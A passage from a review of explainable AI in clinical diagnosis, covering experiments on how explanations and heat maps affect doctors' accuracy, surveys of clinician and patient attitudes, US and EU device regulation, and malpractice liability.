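Step-by-step reasons raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no advice and by 7.2 over the short answer. The second figure measures the effect of the explanation, and its confidence interval barely excluded zero (0.3 to 14.2). After the team adjusted for the radiologists' experience and similar characteristics, the estimate was 7.0 and the interval included zero (−0.9 to 14.9, p = 0.081). Each group had only about 25 radiologists, so one group could easily have been somewhat more skilled than another.

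Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers as well as its explanations, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. One case is 5% of the test, so if every radiologist shown the wrong answer to that case missed it, and every one shown the right answer got it, the case alone would account for 5 of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways, with different results. In a regression that adjusted for whether the advice was correct, radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasons than with the short answer (p = 0.016). When the team kept only the cases where the advice was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasons, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer, and the step-by-step format had no significant effect. The team fairly objects that the second check discards the cases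 where advice made the most difference, but the size of the explanation's own effect remains uncertain.

The figures on wrong advice do not support very well the team's interpretation that step-by-step reasons let radiologists check the advice and catch its errors. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis 30% of the time with step-by-step reasons. With the short answer, they did so 31% of the time if its explanation was also wrong and 25% of the time if the explanation was right.

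The explanations mostly helped radiologists accept correct diagnoses. But radiologists agreed with a correct diagnosis 94% of the time when its step-by-step reasons contained a mistake and 91% when the reasons were correct, which would be surprising if they were checking the steps. These percentages come from only a few cases per format, and radiologists who gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 may have reached it on their own.

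The list of five possible diagnoses did worst, although doctors are trained to think in such lists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing a list of options makes it harder to think of others. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, with or without its help.

### Explanations from a biased model

In these two experiments, the wrong advice came from the ordinary mistakes of a fairly good system. Doctors also need protection from a system that relies on a shortcut and repeatedly makes the same mistake. Cinà and colleagues argued that a doctor who sees what a model relied on could notice such a fault and disregard the diagnosis. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023).

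In one experiment, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a standard model and others from deliberately biased models, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The clinicians were randomly assigned to see either the predictions alone or the predictions with heat maps of the chest X-ray. The heat maps could reveal the bias because they highlighted areas unrelated to the disease.

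Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy far more than the standard model raised it. Adding heat maps to the biased model recovered little of the loss, improving accuracy by about 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2). The true effect could be zero, and even a 7.2-point improvement would not have made up for the whole loss.

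This is the most direct evidence against relying on doctors to spot a shortcut from a heat map. It is consistent with the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, where explanations alone did not lead people to reject a defective network. Hospitals could better protect against biased models by testing for the bias before doctors see any predictions.

### Heat maps that show where to look

Heat maps have been more helpful in a different task. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Julian Senoner and colleagues asked radiologists to look for lung lesions on chest X-rays and collected 5,650 assessments. Some radiologists saw only the AI's score, while others also saw a heat map. The heat map raised their performance by 4.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.1 to 8.3). In a similar experiment, it raised the performance of factory workers inspecting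 electronic products for defects by 7.7 points.

A heat map is probably most useful when it directs a doctor to evidence she can check by eye. It then serves more to guide her attention than to explain how the network reached its output. A lesion has a specific location, so if the heat map marks the upper left lung, a radiologist can look there and see whether one is present. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had to decide which of three diseases was making a patient breathless, and looking more closely at the marked area would often not have settled that.

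### Weighing the advice against other evidence

A doctor can also go wrong by giving correct advice too much or too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists a model's probabilities for chest X-rays and varied whether they also had the patient's history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the model's predictions did not.

The researchers traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the model's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent, although both were based on the same X-ray, and so counted the same evidence twice. The team concluded that, because of these mistakes, it would usually be better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

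An explanation might reduce the double counting by showing the radiologist that the network had responded to a sign she had already noticed. The experiment did not test this, because the radiologists saw only probabilities.

Doctors may not correct their trust in a system when they are given statistics about it. Vinas and colleagues (2026) studied 223 physicians and found that they kept trusting advice that data on patients' outcomes contradicted. This is a problem for proposals to replace explanations with reliability figures. After a bad audit, a hospital may have to withdraw the system or change its threshold, rather than circulate the results and expect doctors to adjust.

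### Asking for the doctor's own judgement first

One possible defence against overreliance is to withhold the AI's advice until doctors have recorded their own diagnosis. The idea is that people who see an answer first tend to anchor on it and look for signs that confirm it. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who argued in 2021 for validation instead of individual explanations, is also an author of the skin study. According to Zewe, Ghassemi's team suggests that making users commit to a hypothesis first may work better than giving them more detailed explanations.

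Xu and colleagues tested whether accuracy depends on when people see the AI's answer. Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The others saw the AI's answer immediately, then reconsidered with it hidden. The order made no clear difference to final accuracy, which differed by half a point between the two groups of lay people and by two points between the two groups of physicians.

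More people met the study's definition of deferential when the AI's answer came first. The share was 8 points higher among lay people and 19 points higher among physicians who read written reasons. Neither difference was statistically significant after adjustment, and the measure has the fault described above, although Columbia DBMI presents the physician figure as the weak point in doctors' resistance. The result justifies a larger experiment but is only a modest reason to redesign a clinic's software.

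Spitzer and colleagues, however, cite research in which suggestions improved diagnoses when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but did little when doctors saw them afterwards. Reluctance to abandon a hypothesis protects a doctor from bad advice, but it may also keep her from using good advice. Which effect matters more depends on how often the system and the doctor are each right.

Recording the doctor's judgement before showing her the AI's advice takes time, since she has to make two decisions about every patient, and a busy doctor might type anything to unlock the advice. But even if this step doesn't change how she responds to the advice, the hospital would have a record of what she thought before the AI influenced her, and could use it to measure how far her findings overlap with the network's.

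### Why the results differ

The next table lists the main comparisons. Except for the skin study, each figure is people's accuracy with an explanation minus their accuracy with similar advice but little or no explanation. The skin study's figure compares their gains from the AI's help.

| Who took part, and what they saw | Effect of the explanation, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, heat maps from biased models | +2.3 | −2.7 to 7.2 |
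| Radiologists looking for lung lesions, heat maps | +4.7 | 1.1 to 8.3 |
| Lay people judging moles, written reasons | +2.9 | −0.6 to 6.4 |
| Primary care physicians naming skin diseases, written reasons | −8.1 | −20.7 to 4.4 |
| Radiologists with quiz cases, step-by-step reasons | +7.2 | 0.3 to 14.2 |

The estimates range from −8 to +7 points, but every interval includes a gain of three points, so some of the apparent conflict may be due to chance. The experiments were large for the field, but most were too small to distinguish a useful explanation from a useless one.

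The remaining differences probably have several causes. Xu and colleagues stress expertise, which fits the contrast between lay people and physicians. But expertise can't explain all the differences, because the radiologists were also experts and seemed to gain from written reasons.

The tasks also differed. Lay people chose between two options and initially got 70% right, whereas the physicians could choose among hundreds of diseases and were usually wrong. A doctor who has no idea what a rash is mainly needs the name of a likely disease, and reasons may add little.

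The two studies also produced their written reasons differently. In the skin study, GPT-4V had to justify a diagnosis that another network had already made. It was told to be brief and to list only criteria it was certain of, which the team thinks may have made it sound more confident. In the radiology study, GPT-4 produced the diagnosis and the reasons together. The skin study is the better test of what an explanation adds, because the same network gave the advice in every format. The radiology study is closer to how doctors use a language model, but it can't fully separate the effect of better reasons from that of better answers.

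The system's accuracy matters as much as any of these. Xu and colleagues compare their result with an earlier experiment by Matthew Groh and colleagues, in which primary care physicians used either a system that was right 84% of the time or one that was right 47% of the time. The gap between the physicians' accuracy on light and dark skin narrowed with the more accurate system and widened with the less accurate one. A persuasive explanation would probably have made both effects larger.

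### What test cases leave out

All these experiments used vignettes, which are prepared cases with no patient present. The physicians in the skin study had only a photograph. They could not ask how long the rash had been there, feel it or see the patient again in a week, any of which might have exposed a wrong diagnosis, however persuasive the AI's explanation was. On the other hand, no participant was ten hours into a shift with patients waiting, which would give a physician a strong reason to accept the first plausible answer.

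The mix of cases was also artificial, because half of the photographs given to lay people showed melanoma. The share is far smaller among the moles that people worry about in everyday life. Most of the AI's melanoma warnings would therefore be false alarms, and a persuasive explanation would mainly lead people without melanoma to see a doctor.

Researchers also have to include much more wrong advice than a good system would give. If a system is wrong in 2% of cases and each doctor sees 20, only about a third of the doctors will see an error. The experiments therefore used systems that were wrong about a fifth of the time, or models with a built-in bias. A doctor who sees an error in every fifth case learns to expect mistakes. After a year with a system that errs once in 50 cases, she may have stopped looking for them, and may scroll past explanations that she used to read carefully. An experiment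 with 12 or 20 cases, completed in one sitting, can't show whether this happens.

None of the experiments measured harm to patients, which Spitzer and colleagues list among the limits of their study. A wrong answer counts the same whether the disease is a mild rash or a cancer. A hospital that already uses a diagnostic system could test whether explanations improve care by showing them to a randomly chosen group of its doctors and following both groups' patients long enough to learn which diagnoses were right.

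## What clinicians, patients and regulators ask for

Experiments can measure how explanations change doctors' decisions, but before hospitals buy a diagnostic system, they also need to know what doctors and patients want from it. Researchers usually ask them. Companies must also satisfy regulators, whose rules differ on whether companies must provide reasons for a system's outputs, results from testing the system, or both.

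### Radiologists who want explanations but might do without

*Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 trainees at one university's hospitals. Of the 46, 42 said that a model had to be explainable before they could trust it. Yet most of the 46 also said that an unexplained model could have a role in their work if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20 people gave both answers.

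The answers are compatible if a radiologist can use a tool without fully trusting it. But the respondents also seem to have used "explainable" to mean several things. Most wanted the model to rely on relevant features of the image, and most wanted heat maps. When asked about model development, they most often chose openness about data preparation, openness about training, and a way for users to correct the model's outputs.

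A heat map is about one patient's diagnosis, while information about the training data helps a radiologist judge whether her patients resemble those the model learned from, and so whether its test results are likely to apply to them. Much of what the respondents called explainability would therefore help them interpret a validation study.

About 78% of respondents considered external tests crucial, and 74% said the same of prospective tests. When judging a model's output, they ranked its performance first, its confidence second and the quality of its explanation third. Only half of the senior radiologists thought an explainable model would be better at revealing bias, and the rest were unsure. Their caution is reasonable, given how poorly heat maps revealed planted shortcuts.

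The sample came from one university, and about half of the respondents had no significant experience with machine learning. Ketabi and colleagues acknowledge that they surveyed few people and asked too few questions about trust.

### Doctors who read heart tracings

Computers have helped to interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs) since the 1950s, so doctors who read them have long received unexplained advice. For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (2025), Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues interviewed 23 British clinicians, including cardiologists, emergency doctors and general practitioners. Most did not trust the programs they already had. One remembered being "terrified" when a machine reported a serious heart attack on a tracing where the clinician could see no sign of it.

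Most of the 23 participants did not particularly want to know how a future AI system reached its decisions, as long as it was highly accurate. Some said that emergency doctors have no time to reason about a computer's output, and one said, "I actually want to know less". Others pointed out that experienced doctors also rely partly on instinct when they read an ECG.

The team was developing an explainable algorithm, so it had no obvious incentive to find that doctors could do without one. However, it defined explainability as the ability to understand every step by which an algorithm produces its output. Few doctors need that much detail, and more might have wanted explainability under a less demanding definition. The clinicians did like tracings coloured to show which parts the algorithm had used, because the colours directed their attention and could help trainees learn.

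The condition "as long as its accuracy was high" also removes much of the reason to want an explanation, because a doctor who already knows that a system is accurate for her patient has less need of one. In practice, she knows how accurate the system was on other patients, and she may want an explanation because she doubts that this result applies to hers.

### Guidance for use

Some clinicians want guidance on using an AI system's output rather than a complete account of the algorithm or a single accuracy figure. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance measures, while the clinicians wanted to know what to do with an output, whether it was relevant to their patient, and how it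 fitted into their work.

For the retinal network, such guidance might tell a nurse to retake a blurred photograph once and then refer the patient. It might also warn her that the developers never tested the network on children. She could follow this advice without knowing anything about the network's weights, but somebody would first have to run the tests that support it.

*Clinicians' Voice* (2024) describes earlier studies with similar results. In one, pathologists wanted to know what data a tool was trained on and whether it tended to be conservative or liberal in its decisions. A pathologist who knows that a tool seldom calls a sample cancerous can give its negative results less weight. Practitioners in another study asked how recent the model was, wanted more guidance on interpreting its explanations, and worried that using it would add to their workload.

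*To explain or not to explain?* (2022) describes the view that clinicians care more about whether a source is trustworthy than about how it produced its information. Doctors can trust a laboratory's results without knowing how they were produced because other people check the laboratory. The Dutch clinicians also left much of the responsibility for trust to institutions, but they said they had little legal or organisational support when an output was uncertain or wrong.

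### What affects ratings of trust

People may not know what affects their own trust. *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI* (Ríos-Díaz, 2026) tested this by asking 275 Spanish health professionals to rate 16 descriptions of clinical AI systems. The descriptions varied in eight ways, including stated accuracy, whether the system gave explanations, whether colleagues agreed about it, and whether its interface was familiar.

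| Feature of the system | Estimated effect on the trust rating |
|---|---|
| Familiar interface | 0.71 |
| Agreement within the team | 0.64 |
| Explainability | 0.63 |
| Stated accuracy | 0.10 |

These results seem to contradict the British interviews, where accuracy mattered most, but the effect of accuracy in such a study depends on which figures the researcher compares. A rise from 90% to 92% would probably affect ratings less than a rise from 60% to 95%. The British clinicians were also imagining a system that was already accurate enough, whereas the Spanish clinicians had to compare systems with different strengths.

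A familiar interface had the largest effect of the four, but a company can put the same interface on a good network or a bad one. Agreement among colleagues is better evidence if they have checked the system's results, but they may only be repeating one another's impressions. The study shows what might persuade clinicians to trust a system, but a hospital should not treat that as evidence that the system is trustworthy.

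### Patients

In American surveys by West Health and Gallup, 56% of 5,330 adults said they would be comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis or treatment if their doctor could overrule it. Only 9% wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review. Among doctors, 36% thought most of their patients would be comfortable with AI making decisions that a doctor could overrule, which suggests that many doctors underestimate their patients' willingness. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) describes the difference between the 56% and the 36% as a 20-point gap, but subtracting one from the other has little meaning because the first is a share of patients and the second is a share of doctors.

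These patients were asked about a doctor's power to overrule the AI, which is different from an explanation. A doctor with that power still needs a way to know when to use it.

Other patients have said directly that they want explanations. Refractor's *AI in Health* reports that 70.2% wanted AI whose steps users could see, even if it was somewhat less accurate, and 72.9% wanted clinicians to make the final decision. It is hard to know how much accuracy they would give up. In the example illustrating London's argument, losing three points of sensitivity meant 300 more missed cases a year. Some patients might change their answer if the question included that number.

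Patients may also prefer different explanations from doctors. *Bioengineer.org*'s news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study with physicians and people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result, such as "with normal blood pressure, your estimated risk would have been 10% instead of 30%".

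That sentence could describe the model correctly but be wrong about the patient's body, as with insulin in the simulated kidney example. A patient could be very satisfied with such an explanation and still draw a dangerous conclusion from it.

Surveys can't show whether an explanation is faithful or improves a diagnosis. In the skin experiment, people more readily followed advice that came with written reasons, even when the advice was wrong. Surveys are better evidence of whether people will accept a system, what information they feel they lack, and which decisions they want a human to make. Those are good reasons to consult people, but a hospital still has to test whether giving them what they ask for helps.

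### An American exemption for advice that doctors can check

US law makes a doctor's ability to check the reasons part of the test for whether some software is a medical device at all. Congress amended the law on medical devices in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Decision-support software falls outside the definition of a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test on a sample such as blood, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
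2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's recorded symptoms or published guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

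Suppose a program recommends a lower drug dose based on a patient's recorded kidney function. If it shows the laboratory value, the guideline and the rule that connects them, a doctor can check the dose against the guideline herself, and the program could qualify for the exemption. It would fail the fourth condition if it gave only the new dose.

In 2022 the FDA issued guidance on how it applies these conditions, and it revised the guidance in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, a program that gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. In the revision, the agency says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

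For the fourth condition, the guidance recommends a plain-language account of the software's inputs, its logic, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. The software should also flag missing or unusual patient data to the doctor. The FDA therefore treats validation results as part of the basis that a doctor should be able to review. The guidance leaves some uncertainty about a neural network that takes only laboratory values. Its developer can describe the training data and report the network's sensitivity, but neither would explain why a particular patient got a particular recommendation.

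The condition concerns what a doctor can review, which may differ from what she actually reviews. A busy doctor might accept the lower dose without opening the guideline. The 2022 guidance treated software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device, partly because doctors have too little time in an emergency to review the basis of the alarm.

The exemption also lets software with visible reasons reach doctors without the FDA checking its accuracy. Even a simple formula can be inaccurate, as the first Epic sepsis model was at Michigan. Although a doctor who reads a formula can spot an absurd factor, she can't tell from the weights how many patients the formula will miss.

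### Why image-reading software remains a device

The retinal network fails the first condition because it analyses photographs, and software that reads X-rays or ECG tracings fails it too. Even an excellent explanation would not exempt any of them. This legal distinction is sensible because a doctor can look up a guideline but often can't verify from a heat map what a network has detected.

A company that wants to sell such a device usually takes one of three routes through the FDA. For most moderate-risk devices, it shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If no similar device exists, it can ask the FDA to create a new category, as the makers of IDx-DR did. The highest-risk devices need full approval, which requires stronger evidence of safety and effectiveness.

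On each route to authorisation, the evidence concerns what the device does. For some software that marks suspicious areas on scans, the company must also test whether the marks improve doctors' readings. The FDA may ask how an algorithm works, but no general rule requires a network to give reasons for each diagnosis. Companies must show that a device performs well enough, but this does not always require a new study of patients, and many authorised AI devices had no such study reported.

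### Clinical evidence in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also puts evidence of performance first. It places most diagnostic software in risk classes that require an independent organisation, called a notified body, to assess the software before sale. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause.

The manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation, a planned review of all the evidence that the device is safe and does what the manufacturer claims. EU guidance for software divides this evidence into three parts. For the retinal network, they would be roughly as follows:

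- **Valid clinical association.** The output, "referable retinopathy", corresponds to a real condition for which referral is appropriate.
- **Technical performance.** The software reliably produces the correct output from the photographs it receives.
- **Clinical performance.** The output is accurate and useful for the patients and clinics the product is meant for.

The manufacturer must show that the output is associated with the disease, but does not have to show which features of the photograph produced the output, so an opaque network can meet this requirement. The manufacturer must also keep collecting clinical evidence after the device goes on sale, which matters for a network that could become less accurate when a clinic changes its cameras.

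### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs assessment by a notified body, as most diagnostic networks do.

Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state its intended purpose, accuracy, known limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A manufacturer could reasonably read this as requiring it to describe any explanations the system offers, rather than to build them. It is less certain whether a system that outputs only a score can be transparent enough for users to interpret.

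Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it fails, interpret its output correctly, and overrule or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. A warning about this bias would be easy to add to the instructions, but the experiments with doctors give little reason to think it would be enough.

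The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission separately proposed changing the device rules so that these duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices.

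### Can a patient demand an explanation?

*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) says that the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR, give patients legal grounds to seek explanations of AI recommendations, but that neither law specifies what a meaningful explanation requires in clinical practice. For most diagnostic devices, the AI Act gives weaker grounds than the paper suggests.

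Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must affect them significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or basic rights. The article covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those for hiring, credit and policing. Diagnostic devices are normally high-risk because of medical device law, which is listed in a different annex, so Article 86 applies to them only if they also have a use listed in Annex III, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency.

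The GDPR may help in a narrower set of cases. It gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a credit check, that a company must explain the procedure and principles actually applied to a person's data, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that the company might give a counterfactual explanation, telling the person how far different data would have changed the result.

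If a system like IDx-DR clears a patient with no doctor involved, the patient could have a fair claim under this rule. A woman has a weaker claim if a radiologist also reads her mammogram, because a person made the decision. Her claim would be stronger if the radiologist approved whatever the system recommended.

The table compares what the different rules accept.

| Rule | Reasons | Test results |
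|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support | Required: a doctor must be able to review the basis of the advice | No FDA check before sale, though the guidance recommends describing validation |
| FDA review of devices | No general duty to explain each diagnosis | Required, in a form that depends on the route and the risk |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | No general duty to explain each diagnosis | Required before sale and updated afterwards |
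| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Users must be able to interpret the output | The instructions must state accuracy and limitations |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Required, but seldom for medical devices | Not a substitute for an explanation |

Both systems of device law are close to London's position, since they allow a well-tested network to be sold even if no one knows which factors it uses. The US exemption takes almost the opposite approach to software that works from written information.

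### Liability for following or overriding a network

Regulatory approval does not settle who pays when a diagnosis is wrong. In a malpractice case, a US court usually asks whether the doctor acted as a reasonably competent doctor would have in the same circumstances. Showing that the doctor followed the system's advice, or that the advice was wrong, is therefore not a complete defence.

Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten physicians for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* because little research had considered how legal worries should affect the design of explanations. They describe physicians as both being and feeling responsible for protecting patients from harmful AI output. If a result is unexplained, a physician may have to defend her response to it years later without being able to say what the result was based on.

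In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Kevin Tobia and colleagues (2021) studied how jurors might judge a doctor who receives advice from an AI. They asked 2,000 US adults about imaginary cases in which the doctor's treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, people judged the doctor more favourably if she had accepted the advice than if she had rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not help her in the same way.

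Radiologists may face legal risk when they overrule an AI system's positive result. Das reports research in *Radiologists who disagree with AI seem to lose in mock jury trials* in which doctors who rejected an AI system's recommendation seemed more likely to lose. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found that mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if the AI had found it than if the AI had missed it too.

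Jurors in such a case see one patient, who they already know had the disease. In the earlier screening example, the network flagged 108 people, of whom 9 had the disease. A doctor who examined those people and cleared most of them would usually be right, but the lawsuit would come from one of the nine. Bernstein and colleagues found that telling jurors the AI's error rate made them less likely to blame the radiologist. Test results could therefore help defend a doctor even when nobody can explain the network's output.

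Mock jurors read short summaries and get no expert testimony, so real trials may turn out differently. But fear of blame can change how doctors behave even without a court ruling. A radiologist who expects to be blamed for overruling a network may protect herself by calling back a healthy woman, who would then have a needless biopsy. The doctor's formal power to overrule the system, which patients and the AI Act rely on, would then protect patients less.

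The manufacturer may also be liable. A new EU Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured patient normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume either point once the patient shows it is likely, and the manufacturer must then rebut it. A company that can't explain why its network missed a tumour would have to rely on its test records, including how often the network missed tumours in similar patients.
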